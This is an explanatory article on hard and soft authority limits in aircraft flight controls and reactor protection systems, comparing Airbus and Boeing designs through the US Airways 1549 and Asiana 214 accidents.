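# Hard and soft authority limits for automation in aircraft and nuclear reactors

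## What it means for automation to have the last word

An authority limit is an automatically enforced boundary on what a human operator's commands can make a machine do. Airliners and nuclear reactors both have such limits, which are broadly either hard, meaning the operator cannot override them, or soft, meaning they warn and resist but eventually give way. Airbus has favoured hard limits on its airliners since the late 1980s, while Boeing has favoured soft ones. Reactors have protection systems that shut them down whether or not the operators agree. The choice between hard and soft limits matters most when the operator and the automatic system give conflicting commands at the same time.

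One such conflict lasted a few seconds at the end of US Airways Flight 1549. On 15 January 2009 the Airbus A320 lost almost all thrust in both engines after striking a flock of geese near New York, and its captain glided it down to the Hudson River. Close to the water he pulled back on the sidestick, the small control lever beside his seat, to raise the nose and soften the touchdown. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the stick reached its rear stop two seconds before touchdown and stayed there. The captain was therefore commanding the largest angle between the wing and the oncoming air that the control system would ever allow at that weight and flap setting, which was 17.5°. The actual angle was 13° to 14°, about 3.5° less than he was commanding.

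The shortfall came from the flight control computers, which sit between the stick and the tail. Low speed had put the aircraft into a mode that Airbus calls alpha protection, which is meant to keep the wing from stalling. In this mode, the computers can weaken a pilot's nose-up commands. An Airbus simulation showed the aircraft in this mode from 150 feet down, with the computers weakening the pilot's commands below 100 feet. In a forum thread called *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, pilots quoted the investigation's performance study, which attributed the weakening to a damping term meant to suppress the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back again. The nose rose from 9.5° to 11° and then sank back to 9.5°, although the pilot held the stick fully back for the last two seconds.

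It is harder to say whether this did any harm. All 155 people aboard survived. In *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, states flatly that the protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB, more cautiously, found that the aircraft gave the maximum performance available for its weight and configuration at that time, and that the protection let the captain pull fully back with no risk of a stall. It attributed the difficult flare to low airspeed, which in the last 200 feet was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed the system lets a crew select. It recommended teaching pilots that the protection can weaken their commands. The forum's critics asked why a term that damps a slow oscillation should act a few feet above the water, where no such oscillation has time to develop. The question is fair, but the investigators' analysis of the protection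 gives no figure for how much softer the landing would have been without it.

### The terms

On the Hudson the computers had final authority, meaning they decided the outcome when the human and the automation commanded different things. Alpha protection is a hard limit, meaning the human cannot exceed it with the normal controls while the system is working. A soft limit discourages the human with warnings and heavier controls, but the human can exceed it by persisting. Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, illustrated the contrast with the force a pilot can put on the wings by pulling up. Airbus software limits that force to 2.5 times the aircraft's weight. The Boeing 777 sounds warnings and makes the controls heavier, but a pilot who keeps pulling can put more force on the wings.

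The condition "while the system is working" matters because failures can take an Airbus out of "normal law", its fully protected control mode, and into modes with reduced protection or none. As long as nothing fails, the limit applies to every pilot. An FAA document on flight testing calls such functions "non-overridable" and notes that they may prevent even test pilots from reaching the dive speeds that a test is supposed to demonstrate.

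An operator overrides an automatic action by getting past it with the normal controls while the system stays on, and disables the system by switching it off or removing its inputs so that it no longer acts. Writers often say "override" for both. Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a paper for the Air Line Pilots Association, credits the Embraer EMB-145 with the most extensive "over-ride" of its stall protection, but the button he describes disables the protection. It is on the control yoke and disconnects the autopilot, the elevator trim and the stick pusher, a device that shoves the control column forward as a stall approaches. A pilot who overrides a protection still has it a moment later, whereas one who disables it must know the right switch, find it under stress and then fly without the protection. The 777, as Evans described it, allows both, since a pilot can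 pull through the added force or take direct control with a single guarded switch. Airbus had no single switch that did this.

Regulators have not chosen between hard and soft limits. The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017) records that authorities had certified envelope protection since the late 1980s through special conditions, each written for one applicant's design, and that no harmonised standard existed. A safety recommendation on new aircraft designs, reproduced in SKYbrary's *SE040* (2022), asks manufacturers for protection "using hard or soft limits" without specifying which.

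### Three questions to put to every case

The terms "hard" and "soft" describe only whether the human can exceed the limit. It matters as much whether the human can start the protective action and whether they can stop it. A system can be permissive in one of these respects and strict in another, and many disputes about pilot authority are about starting or stopping the protective action.

A pilot can usually exceed a stick pusher's limit by holding the column back against it. In some early designs, however, the crew could not stop the pusher from acting because they had no way to switch it off. Rogers notes that crews facing a malfunctioning pusher had to keep up heavy back-pressure to counteract it.

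Ground-sensing logic poses the opposite problem. Airliners lock out reverse thrust and the ground spoilers (panels that kill the wing's lift after landing) until sensors detect that the aircraft has landed, because deploying them in the air would be disastrous. In older designs, Rogers explains, a pilot could still deploy them by hand when the sensors were wrong. An early version of the A320 removed that option. A crew that has landed on a wet runway with too little weight on the wheels cannot deploy these stopping devices, even though it is not trying to exceed any limit.

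On Flight 1549, alpha protection made it impossible for the captain to exceed the angle-of-attack limit. The mode started automatically at low speed, though an Airbus pilot can also activate it deliberately by pulling the stick fully back to get the most lift from the wing. Letting go of the stick would not have stopped it, because the system would have returned the wing to the angle at which protection begins and held it there. In a nuclear reactor, operators can start a trip, the rapid shutdown also called a scram, by hand. How far they may stop the automatic actions that go with it is contested, and nuclear regulation has its own rule on this.

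Rogers objects that strict limits replace pilot error with design error. He argues that a system no pilot can override presupposes that its designer foresaw every contingency. In his view, pilots should have authority up to the aircraft's structural and aerodynamic limits, but not necessarily beyond them. Even the pilots' side therefore accepts some boundary, and the dispute is over where it lies and who may cross it in an emergency.

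### Stall, load factor and fly-by-wire

Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon, and the UK regulator, the CAA, suggests that pilots judge it by comparing where the aeroplane is pointing with where it is moving. Flight 1549 touched the water with its nose 9.5° above the horizon while descending along a path 3.4° below the horizon. The sum of these angles is 12.9°, close to the investigators' calculation of about 13°.

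Lift grows with angle of attack up to a critical value. Past that value, the air separates from the wing's upper surface, lift falls, and the wing stalls. Only lowering the nose will restore lift. The FAA's *Angle of Attack Awareness* states that stalls result from too large an angle of attack, not from low speed itself. A given wing has a fixed critical angle in each configuration. Changing the configuration changes both that angle and the software's limits. When the crew of Flight 1549 extended the flaps, the maximum angle the computers would allow rose from 11° to 17.5°.

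Load factor is lift divided by weight, expressed in g. Level flight takes 1 g, while turning or pulling up takes more. Lift equals ½ρV²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C a coefficient that depends on angle of attack and peaks near the critical angle. Set lift equal to n times the weight, with C at its peak, and the speed at which the wing stalls comes out as

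stall speed at n g = stall speed at 1 g × √n.

A level turn at 60° of bank requires 2 g. Stall speed rises with the square root of the load factor, so the turn raises it by about 41%. This agrees with the 40% given in a worked example from the GAJSC, an American aviation safety committee.

Which limit a pilot meets first depends on airspeed. An aircraft flying at 1.2 times its 1 g stall speed can pull no more than 1.44 g before the wing stalls. To reach 2.5 g, it must fly at nearly 1.6 times that stall speed. Below that, angle of attack is the constraint, so removing a load factor limit would not let the pilot pull harder. At higher speeds the wing can produce more than 2.5 g, and the strength of the structure becomes the constraint. Designers add a 50% margin to the 2.5 g design load, so the airframe should bear about 3.75 g. Most of the argument about whether pilots should be able to pull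 harder concerns loads between 2.5 g and 3.75 g.

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speed, angle of attack, bank and load factor within which it is designed to fly. Fly-by-wire made it practical to enforce the whole envelope. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick has no mechanical link to the control surfaces; computers read its position and send electrical signals to hydraulic actuators. According to Airbus (2023), the technology began on Concorde and was broadly introduced with the A320 in 1988. A certification notice for an Embraer jet in the Federal Register (2013) says that the control laws, the rules by which the computers turn stick movements into surface movements, change as the aircraft approaches or passes a limit. On the A320, once the angle of attack passes a threshold, the stick's position sets the angle of attack directly, and pulling the stick fully back commands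 the maximum allowed. Fly-by-wire does not require hard limits, however, and the 777 uses it with soft ones.

### The trip and the heat that follows it

A reactor makes heat by a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium nuclei, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. A trip drives control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons faster than fission supplies them, and the chain reaction dies out.

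A reactor keeps producing heat after the control rods stop the chain reaction, because the radioactive fragments left by fission continue to decay. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts this residual heat at roughly 7% of the earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. *The embers of fission*, on the French site La Radioactivité, gives 1.5% after an hour; the exact figure depends on how long and at what power the reactor had been running. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, notes that 1% is 30 megawatts in a large plant producing 3,000 megawatts of heat. Immediately after shutdown, the same plant would produce about 210 megawatts. If nothing carries that heat away, the core's temperature climbs until the fuel melts, as Nuclear Power Training's *Calculation of Decay Heat* explains.

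Reactor protection has to shut the reactor down and then keep it cool, and the question of who may stop a protective action is mostly about cooling. The shutdown, or trip, inserts the control rods within seconds, and an operator then has little reason to want them out. Cooling has to continue for days or longer. Part of it may come from safety injection, the emergency pumping of water into the cooling circuit, and someone eventually has to decide when to stop the pumps.

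A tripped reactor with working cooling is in a safe state, meaning operators can keep it there without further danger. An airliner in flight has no comparable state, so a spurious actuation, a protective action taken when nothing required it, can be more dangerous in an aircraft. A needless nose-down command at low altitude can kill everyone on board, while a needless reactor trip usually results in the loss of some hours of electricity generation.

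### Four ways a conflict can end

When a human and the automation disagree, either may be right, and the automation may prevail or the human may override or disable it. The automation is right if its command would lead to a better outcome than the human's, but this is hard to judge because only one of the two commands is carried out.

On the Hudson the automation plainly prevailed over the captain. The NTSB found that he could pull fully back without stalling, which suggests that the limit was justified. But 3.5° of angle of attack went unused, which suggests that the limit may have been set in the wrong place. Settling this would require simulating the same final seconds without the damping term. Investigators did run ditching trials in an A320 simulator, but the results are suggestive at most. In 11 of 12 usable attempts, pilots touched down on paths between 1.5° and 3.6° below the horizontal,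 compared with 3.4° in the accident and a target of 0.5°. The one who did better, an Airbus test pilot, came in fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and let the speed fall. This suggests that airspeed was the main difficulty, but it doesn't show how much the protection contributed.

The four outcomes also leave very different amounts of evidence. When wrong automation prevails, or a human overrides automation that was right, the result may be a wreck or a damaged core that investigators study for months or years. A crew that gets past a faulty system may leave an incident report. But if a pilot pulls too hard, the computers hold the wing short of the stall, and the aircraft lands on time, there is no accident to investigate. The weakened pilot commands on Flight 1549 are on public record only because geese had already destroyed the engines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing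 Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists occurrences that the aviation industry must report even when no accident follows, but such a report does not show what would have happened if the aircraft had obeyed the pilot.

Accident records tend to undercount the accidents that hard limits prevent. For the same reason, a manufacturer who claims that its limits have prevented many unrecorded accidents lacks the evidence to show it. Rogers, a critic of hard limits, accepts that protection systems have tended to improve accident rates over the years, citing a 1998 Airbus study. He adds that when a protection system helped cause an accident, the crew was often unable to counter it.

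## Airbus limits that pilots cannot exceed

Bernard Ziegler, a former fighter pilot who joined Airbus as chief test pilot in 1972 and later ran its engineering, did much to put hard limits on the A320. Airbus (2021) credits him with realising what digital fly-by-wire made possible, including envelope protection in the control software. His concern was loss of control in flight, where a crew lets a flyable aircraft stall, roll over or overspeed and corrects it too late or not at all. Yannick Malinge, Airbus's head of product safety, had worked under Ziegler. In *A Tribute to Bernard Ziegler*, Malinge (2021) recalls that Ziegler expected the change to reduce this risk significantly and needed tenacity to win over sceptics. Malinge also lists more ordinary benefits of fly-by-wire, such as fewer mechanical parts, less work for pilots and common handling across aircraft types.

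Inner Airmanship (2019), a pilot's blog, quotes Ziegler from the 2009 book *Fly by Wire* as saying that "flying for the airlines is not supposed to be an adventure" and that the pilot's job was to make decisions, stay awake and manage the systems. He was talking about autopilots, but the same view fits a control system that blocks some commands. A company tribute is good evidence of what Ziegler believed, but the accident rates Malinge cites only weakly support his view, because they compare generations of aircraft that differ in many other ways.

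### What normal law limits

In normal law, pulling or pushing the sidestick commands a load factor (or a pitch rate at low speed), and moving it sideways commands a roll rate. With the stick at neutral, the aircraft holds its flight path and, up to 33° of bank, its bank angle. The computers work out which surfaces to move to achieve the commanded load factor or rate, so they can limit the command before any surface moves.

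Two documents give the values for these limits. FAA's *Special Conditions* (1988) sets out the American regulator's terms for accepting the A320, mostly as minimum values that the limits had to allow. Albright's *Airbus Control Laws* (2015) gives the actual limits for the larger A330 and A340, reproduced from Airbus's 2005 training manual. *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, from the flight simulator project FlyByWire, lists the same kinds of protection for the A320, though individual figures may differ.

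| Protection | Limit in the A330/A340 manual | What the FAA required of the A320 |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps and slats in | +2.5 g to −1 g | At least +2.5 g; −0.5 g or lower |
| Load factor, flaps or slats out | +2 g to 0 g | At least +2 g; 0 g or lower |
| Pitch | 30° up (25° at low speed), 15° down | Enough for normal and emergency manoeuvres |
| Bank | 67° | At least 65° |
| High speed | No nose-down authority about 16 knots above maximum operating speed | Free access to all speeds up to the overspeed warning |
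| Angle of attack | Just short of the stall | Suitable handling right up to the limit |

The positive load factor limit of 2.5 g is the lowest the FAA would accept. The FAA set no upper bound and did not require a limiter. If a manufacturer set the limit above the structure's design load, the FAA wanted a strong, obvious feel in the control to help keep pilots from accidentally exceeding that load. The 1988 conditions therefore allowed something close to a soft limit on load factor, but Airbus chose a hard one.

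Pilots cannot bank the aircraft beyond 67°, a limit that follows from the load factor limit. A level turn at bank angle φ requires a load factor of 1/cos φ, which reaches 2.5 at 66.4°, so a steeper level turn would exceed the 2.5 g limit. A soft limit applies at 33°. The pilot can keep the aircraft banked more steeply than this only by holding the stick over, and if he lets go, the aircraft rolls back to 33°.

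Pitch protection slows the aircraft's rotation over the last 5° so that the nose does not overshoot the limit. Airbus justifies the limit in the manual by saying that even the most extreme emergency does not call for a steeper attitude. The rudder has no such protection in normal law.

Once the aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed, high-speed protection adds a nose-up demand of up to 1.75 g to the pilot's input. If the pilot keeps pushing the stick forward, nose-down authority gradually falls to zero. In a dive with the stick free, the aircraft slightly overshoots the maximum operating speed and then recovers by itself. With the stick held fully forward, it overshoots by much more but stays below its design dive speed, the highest speed its structure is designed for.

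The FAA let Airbus take high-speed protection into account in the A320's structural design. Engineers ordinarily find the dive speed by assuming that an upset puts the aircraft into a shallow dive for 20 seconds before the pilot recovers. For the A320, they could allow for automatic recovery, and the FAA accepted that this might narrow the margin between cruising speed and dive speed. In exchange, it required Airbus to show that the aircraft was free from flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration that can break a wing or tail, up to at least specified speeds. The FAA (2012) noted that it had extended the 1988 conditions, including the revised dive speed, to the A318, A319 and A321. Airbus could not simply add an override to high-speed protection, because some of the proof that the airframe is strong enough depends on the protection working.

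### Alpha-prot, alpha-floor and alpha-max

Airbus uses three thresholds for angle of attack, which engineers write as the Greek letter alpha. Alpha-prot is the angle at which protection engages. At alpha-floor, a larger angle, the engines go to full thrust regardless of where the thrust levers are. Alpha-max is the largest angle the computers allow. Airbus's *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) explains that test pilots first find the stalling angle in flight, then tune the three thresholds through steady and abrupt manoeuvres.

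Suppose an aircraft on approach would stall at 110 knots. Its approach speed under the FAA's conditions is at least 1.23 times that, or about 135 knots. The pilot has disconnected the automatic thrust, the engines are idling, and the pilot is trying to hold altitude while the speed falls by one knot every second.

For the first few seconds, the pilot does not need to touch the stick. The computers raise the nose to keep the flight path level, and automatic trim adjusts the tailplane. Both stop at alpha-prot. The stick then commands angle of attack, from alpha-prot at neutral to alpha-max at fully back. If the pilot leaves the stick alone, the aircraft begins a gentle descent at alpha-prot. The pilot has to pull back to stay level, and having to do so serves as a warning. The computers also retract the speed brakes if they are out and reduce the bank limit from 67° to 45°.

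The pilot pulls the stick back and soon reaches its rear stop. An automated voice may already have called "speed, speed, speed". At the alpha-floor threshold, the engines go to full thrust and the aircraft starts to climb at a low and fairly constant airspeed. The FAA wanted crews to be able to bank 40° at approach speed without triggering alpha-floor, and it calculated that this puts the threshold at about 1.08 times the stall speed in straight flight. In the example, the aircraft slows to that speed, 118 knots, after about 17 seconds, although a large enough pull on the stick can trigger the thrust earlier.

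Alpha-floor does not operate in every situation, and the pilot can cancel its thrust by disconnecting the automatic thrust. If the pilot does so and keeps the stick back, the angle of attack rises to alpha-max and stops there. The pilot can still make gentle turns, but the computers are now holding the angle of attack rather than altitude. If the aircraft flies 5% slower than the speed at which the wing can support it in level flight at alpha-max, lift drops to about 90% of weight and the flight path bends downward. The aircraft may then descend towards the ground even though the wing has not stalled.

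When a pilot pulls the stick fully back at high speed, the aircraft reaches its load factor limit first. As it slows, angle of attack becomes the limit, and the load factor available to the pilot falls until it reaches 1 g at the alpha-max speed. The computers switch from one limit to the other while the pilot keeps the stick against the stop.

### The case that a hard limit adds authority

Airbus argues that this arrangement gives pilots more usable authority. On an aircraft without limits, a pilot who needs maximum performance has to find the limit by feel, and risks stalling or overstressing the airframe. In the manual that Albright reproduces, Airbus says that airline pilots are not used to flying by g, and that in emergencies their use of it is "initially hesitant and then aggressive". In the same manual, Airbus tells pilots to pull the stick fully back and keep it there when a ground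 proximity warning calls for an immediate pull-up. Airbus wrote in a 2023 flight-test note that the protection has to be robust enough for the pilot "to stand on".

The benefit of a hard limit depends mostly on how pilots behave. After a failure removes the angle-of-attack limit, the A330 and A340 sound a stall warning at 1.03 times the stall speed. A pilot who held the aircraft exactly at that warning would be using about 94% (1/1.03²) of the maximum lift the wing could produce at that speed. The hard limit, alpha-max, is also slightly below the stall angle. A perfect pilot would gain little from it, and might lose something at high speed, where a soft limit would allow more than 2.5 g. A frightened pilot who pulls gently for two seconds and then too hard could gain a great deal. Flight tests of pull-ups to avoid terrain have tried to measure the difference.

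Airbus tells crews to apply full back stick "without any limitation" when they need it, but to begin stall recovery immediately if a stall warning sounds, because the aircraft may have dropped into a control law without protection. The correct response to the same emergency can therefore change from pulling to pushing within a second, and the crew has to notice the warning to know that it has changed.

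### What the FAA asked for in return

When the FAA proposed its conditions for the A320, one commenter asked for a way to override the limits and cited studies in which pilots said they wanted one. The FAA declined, answering that the limits in normal law were broad enough for safe, controllable manoeuvring, that certain failures would remove them, and that a separate condition ensured the aircraft could recover from abnormal attitudes. It based its decision on where Airbus had set the limits, not on who should have final authority.

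The conditions required each protection to come in smoothly and leave the pilot able to change flight path, speed and attitude as needed. Two protections acting at once could not interfere with each other or take the wrong priority. The aircraft had to remain safe if gusts or a sharp manoeuvre carried it past a limit. No failure, including a sensor failure, was allowed to tighten a limit so far that the aircraft could no longer manoeuvre safely. Later cases of false sensor data tested this requirement. If the aircraft did leave its envelope, the protections could not hinder its recovery.

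The FAA also relaxed its stall-warning requirement for the A320, which needs no warning while its angle-of-attack limiter is working and the pilot cannot stall the aircraft. If the limiter fails, a warning must come early enough for the pilot to recover without stalling.

The FAA required that a crew climbing out at the minimum take-off safety speed be able to bank 25° without triggering alpha-floor, which automatically raises the engines to full power. A commenter wanted 20° and warned that the stricter figure might lead to the removal of alpha-floor, which would reduce safety. The FAA kept 25°, which matched the French requirement, and replied that a slightly higher minimum speed would make up any shortfall. It calculated that with 20°, a crew climbing on one engine at reduced thrust would have had a margin of only about 4 knots before alpha-floor triggered, which gusts could easily use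 up.

FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023), written for the long-range A321neo XLR, replaced the separate numerical conditions with six general ones. For example, envelope protection must not "unduly limit" manoeuvring or impede recovery from wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can reduce an aircraft's airspeed. The FAA acknowledged that limits can restrict manoeuvrability, and noted that pilots can override some manufacturers' protections but not others'. The Air Line Pilots Association, for which Rogers had written his 1999 criticism of strict limits, sent the only comment, which supported the conditions. Its support for these safeguards does not necessarily mean that the union had come to prefer hard limits.

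*CS 25.143 General*, part of the design code for large aircraft from the European regulator EASA, still requires any load factor limiter to allow at least 2.5 g when the system is working normally, unless the wing cannot produce that much lift.

### How a crew loses the protection

Normal law remains active after any single failure, according to Airbus, but some combinations of failures remove part or all of the protection. On the A330 and A340, the loss of two hydraulic systems can put the aircraft into alternate law. The failure of all three air data units, which supply airspeed and altitude, leads to direct law. On the A320, according to FlyByWire, certain double or triple failures trigger alternate law, and direct law results mainly from the loss of two or three inertial reference units, which sense the aircraft's attitude and motion.

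Alternate law keeps the load factor limit, so a pilot still cannot easily overstress the airframe. The pilot can stall the aircraft, however, because a stall warning replaces the angle-of-attack limit. An overspeed warning likewise replaces high-speed protection. Pitch protection is lost in the original design. On the A330 and A340, the type of failure determines whether bank protection remains, and FlyByWire describes it as lost on the A320. In alternate law, the A320 also has speed stability, which pushes the nose down as the aircraft nears the stall and raises it when the speed gets too high. The pilot can override speed stability with the sidestick, so it is a soft limit that replaces the hard limit in place before the failure.

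In direct law, the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick, the pilot trims by hand, and only the stall and overspeed warnings remain. If the electronic controls fail completely, the crew can keep the aircraft stable with the trim wheel and rudder pedals while they try to restore a computer.

In an extreme upset, the computers also drop every protection except the load factor limit, so that the other limits do not obstruct the recovery, as the FAA had required. The Wise Pilot's *Abnormal Attitudes Law* gives the thresholds, any one of which triggers this change. They include a bank above 125° and a nose more than 50° above or 30° below the horizon.

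A pilot cannot simply select one of these laws. According to AirInsight, a trade publication, Boeing's 787 and Bombardier's CSeries let pilots fly without the protections, as the 777 does, but Airbus does not offer this option. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes envelope protection as the last of three barriers, after automatic flight and crew awareness. It exists partly for crews who have lost track of the situation and are making the wrong inputs. Airbus probably doesn't provide a switch because those same crews could use it to turn the protection off.

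Pilots can still disable normal law indirectly by switching off equipment it needs. If a crew turns off two of the three air data units, the computers treat this as a double failure and revert to alternate law. Turning off enough of the flight control computers also removes normal law. Airbus warns that crews can also lose it by accident. An A320 has two flight augmentation computers, which among other things damp the aircraft's side-to-side swinging. After a certain rudder fault, the crew is supposed to reset them one at a time. Resetting both at once temporarily removes normal law and its protections, and Airbus has reworded the procedure to make that mistake less likely.

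A crew that disables protection this way cannot remove only the limit causing the problem. On aircraft without recent upgrades, losing two air data units also disconnects the autopilot and automatic thrust.

### New limits in alternate law

Since 2020, Airbus has been adding alerts and protections to alternate law, mostly by bringing features of the newer A350 to older types. Some additions only warn the pilots, such as a red "STALL" message that now accompanies the audible stall warning, and a voice callout of "bank, bank" beyond 45° in alternate and direct law. On updated A320s, a failure of both flight augmentation computers still leads to alternate law, but the normal-law protections stay on, although they may be less effective.

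The largest change is a pitch limit in alternate law, which applies when the flaps and slats are retracted. A pilot who holds the stick back can raise the nose only to a maximum that varies with altitude. If the pilot releases the stick, the computers hold the nose no higher than a separate limit. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) claims only that this delays a potential stall during prolonged nose-up inputs, like those that stalled Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The aircraft can still stall within the pitch limit, because a stall depends on angle of attack. For example, an aircraft with its nose 10° above the horizon, falling along a path 20° below it, has an angle of attack of 30° and has stalled. Airbus supplies the change as a software update that takes about five hours or less to install. By early 2026, 20% of the A320 family and none of the A330s had it, and the A380 version was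 still in development.

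## Boeing limits that pilots can push through, and the Asiana 214 crash

The 777, which entered service in 1995, was Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, explains its soft limits from inside the company. He calls hard limits envelope "limiting" and soft ones envelope "protection". Boeing gave the pilot final authority over the flight controls. The 777 has protection throughout, and Bartley writes that "none of these features limit the action of the pilot".

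Boeing also wanted the 777 to feel familiar, so it kept the column, wheel and pedals of its older aircraft and made the flight deck controls very similar to those of the 747-400, which had mechanical flight controls. The column gets heavier at higher airspeeds, as pilots of conventional jets expect. When the autopilot is flying, actuators move the column and wheel so that the crew can see what it is doing.

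### How the resistance works

When a pilot rolls the 777 past a set bank angle, one of these actuators turns the wheel the other way. The pilot can overpower the actuator and keep rolling. Boeing kept this arrangement on the 787. According to a training quiz on the pilots' site SmartCockpit, the 787's wheel force rolls the aircraft back to within 30° of bank unless the pilot resists it, and turning the wheel fully always commands the maximum roll. On an Airbus, the pilot cannot exceed the 67° bank limit by pushing harder.

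Stall and overspeed protection work through the trim, which pilots normally use to remove the force they are holding on the column. On the 787, the trim switches set a reference speed at which the column needs no force. The computers stop the pilot from trimming to a speed that is too low or too high. At low altitude, the lower limit is roughly the minimum manoeuvring speed, shown by the top of an amber band on the airspeed display. A pilot can fly slower than this, but only by pulling the column continuously and harder than usual. As the aircraft gets closer to a stall, a stick shaker vibrates the column. Flying faster than the maximum operating speed takes a continuous push at twice the normal force.

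The 777 can also add thrust by itself. The forum post *777 THR mode logic* includes what appears to be a passage from Boeing's manual on how the autothrottle, the system that moves the thrust levers, does this. An armed but inactive autothrottle switches itself on if the speed falls close to the point where the stick shaker would start. It then restores the minimum manoeuvring speed or the crew's selected speed, whichever is higher. Pilots call this feature "wake-up". It resembles alpha-floor, the automatic full thrust on an Airbus.

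One protection on the 787 gives the pilot no warning through the column. It reduces the elevator's movement if the computers calculate that the tail is about to hit the runway. The pilot can override it by continuing to pull, but until then he gets less nose-up movement than he commanded, as the captain of Flight 1549 did in his flare.

Pilots can disable the protections as well as override them. The 787's autopilot disengage bar removes bank protection, and the 777's guarded switch disconnects the primary flight computers, so the pilot's inputs reach the actuators without passing through those computers. The 787 has a similar switch, which the crew can return to "auto" to try to restore the computers. Failures can also remove the protections. A 777 that loses all its air data, for example, drops into a "secondary" mode without envelope protection. Airbus aircraft lose most of their hard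 limits after comparable failures, so the two designs differ much less once the sensors have failed.

Boeing put soft limits on the 777's flight controls but a hard limit on its thrust. Rogers points out that one engine offered on the 777-200 can produce between 74,500 and 84,600 pounds of thrust, depending on the rating the airline chooses. Engineers fix that rating in the engine's computer, and crews of the lighter versions cannot get the extra thrust even in an emergency. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-90, by contrast, a pilot can push the throttles through a bar to get emergency thrust.

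### Columns and sidesticks

Boeing's soft limits require controls that can resist the pilot's input, and the 777's column and wheel already had the necessary machinery. Bank protection uses the same kind of actuator that moves the controls during autopilot flight. A mechanical link joins the two pilots' controls, so both pilots feel the resistance. A column also suits large forces because a pilot can brace and pull with both arms. The force needed to deliberately exceed a limit can therefore be much greater than the force used in ordinary flying.

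An Airbus pilot moves the sidestick with one hand against springs, and the captain's and first officer's sticks move independently. To copy Boeing's force cues, Airbus would have had to put motors in both sticks, link them, and keep all the forces, from routine to emergency, within what a wrist can comfortably apply. A hard limit needs none of this because the computers can cap the command without moving the stick.

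Soft limits were still possible with a sidestick, although it made force cues difficult. Airbus's own 33° bank limit is soft and needs no added force on the stick. Rogers suggested another method, a button on the sidestick that would raise the load factor limit from 2.5 g to 3 g with one press and to 3.5 g with a second. Evans reports that John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that the extra half g could turn an incipient stall into a full one, and that there were no data on which to base procedures or training for the button. These objections would apply equally to an override on a column. Manufacturers have since built motor-driven sidesticks, including those on Gulfstream's G500 business jet. The hardware of the 1980s probably made hard limits more convenient for Airbus, but Ziegler's concern about loss of control had already given the company a reason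 to want them.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a 777 arriving from Seoul with 307 people aboard, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The pilot flying had been an A320 captain for more than five years and was training as a captain on the 777. The pilot in the other seat was an experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor.

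The runway's electronic glide slope was out of service, so the crew flew a visual approach. Five nautical miles out, they were about 400 feet too high. According to NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the pilot tried to lose this height by selecting "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to a preselected altitude. He had already set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case he had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which ended automatic speed control.

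By design, pulling the levers back put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, which cuts power to the motors that move the levers, so the autothrottle controls neither thrust nor speed. The word "HOLD" appeared at the top of the pilots' displays, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit remembered seeing the change.

The times and speeds below come from the NTSB's timeline, which Albright reproduces at length. The crew had selected an approach speed of 137 knots, and the reference landing speed was 132 knots.

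| Seconds before impact | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | About 1,400 ft | 165–169 knots | Autothrottle changes to HOLD |
| 35 | 500 ft | 137 knots | Speed is correct, but the engines are at idle and the descent is too steep |
| 26 | 331 ft | 130 knots | Runway lights show the aircraft slightly low |
| 19 | 219 ft | 122 knots | Runway lights show it far too low |
| 11 | 124 ft | 114 knots | Four chimes sound: the first low-speed alert |
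| 7 | About 90 ft | About 110 knots | Instructor says "speed" and advances the thrust levers |
| 4 | About 40 ft | 103 knots | Stick shaker starts |

The low-speed alert came when the aircraft was 23 knots below its selected speed. The NTSB explained that Boeing had designed the alert to prevent stalls in cruise, where a crew has height to spare. On approach, an alert also has to allow for how close the ground is and how long idling engines take to build up thrust. Tests showed that a go-around begun at 124 feet, the height at which the alert sounded, would probably have avoided the impact, but the crew would have had to respond instantly. By the time the stick shaker started, the instructor had already pushed the thrust levers forward.

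The 777's thrust levers also give pilots a cue, because they move when the autothrottle adjusts the engines. They stayed at idle for over a minute, but nobody acted on it. Meanwhile, the pilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path, which slowed the aircraft further. The NTSB judged that if he had flown the 777 by hand more often in training, he would most likely have used the trim better, noticed the falling speed and added power. About 200 feet above the ground, at least one of the pilots noticed that the aircraft was slow and low, but nobody added thrust for several more seconds.

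### The override that disabled the autothrottle

The pilot had meant only to override the autothrottle. He told investigators he expected it to take over again when he released the levers, and to add thrust automatically if the aircraft reached its minimum speed, as alpha-floor does on the A320. Instead, overriding it in that mode disabled it. An NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation confirmed that wake-up was unavailable in HOLD. A column published by Informa Markets calls it a paradox that an autothrottle the crew had disconnected would have activated at low speed, while one still connected but in HOLD would not.

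On visual approaches, Asiana crews customarily switched off both flight directors, the displays that guide a pilot's steering, and then turned the instructor's on again. On this flight, the instructor mistakenly switched off only the other pilot's. Switching both off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to speed control, and the NTSB found that it would then have held 137 knots.

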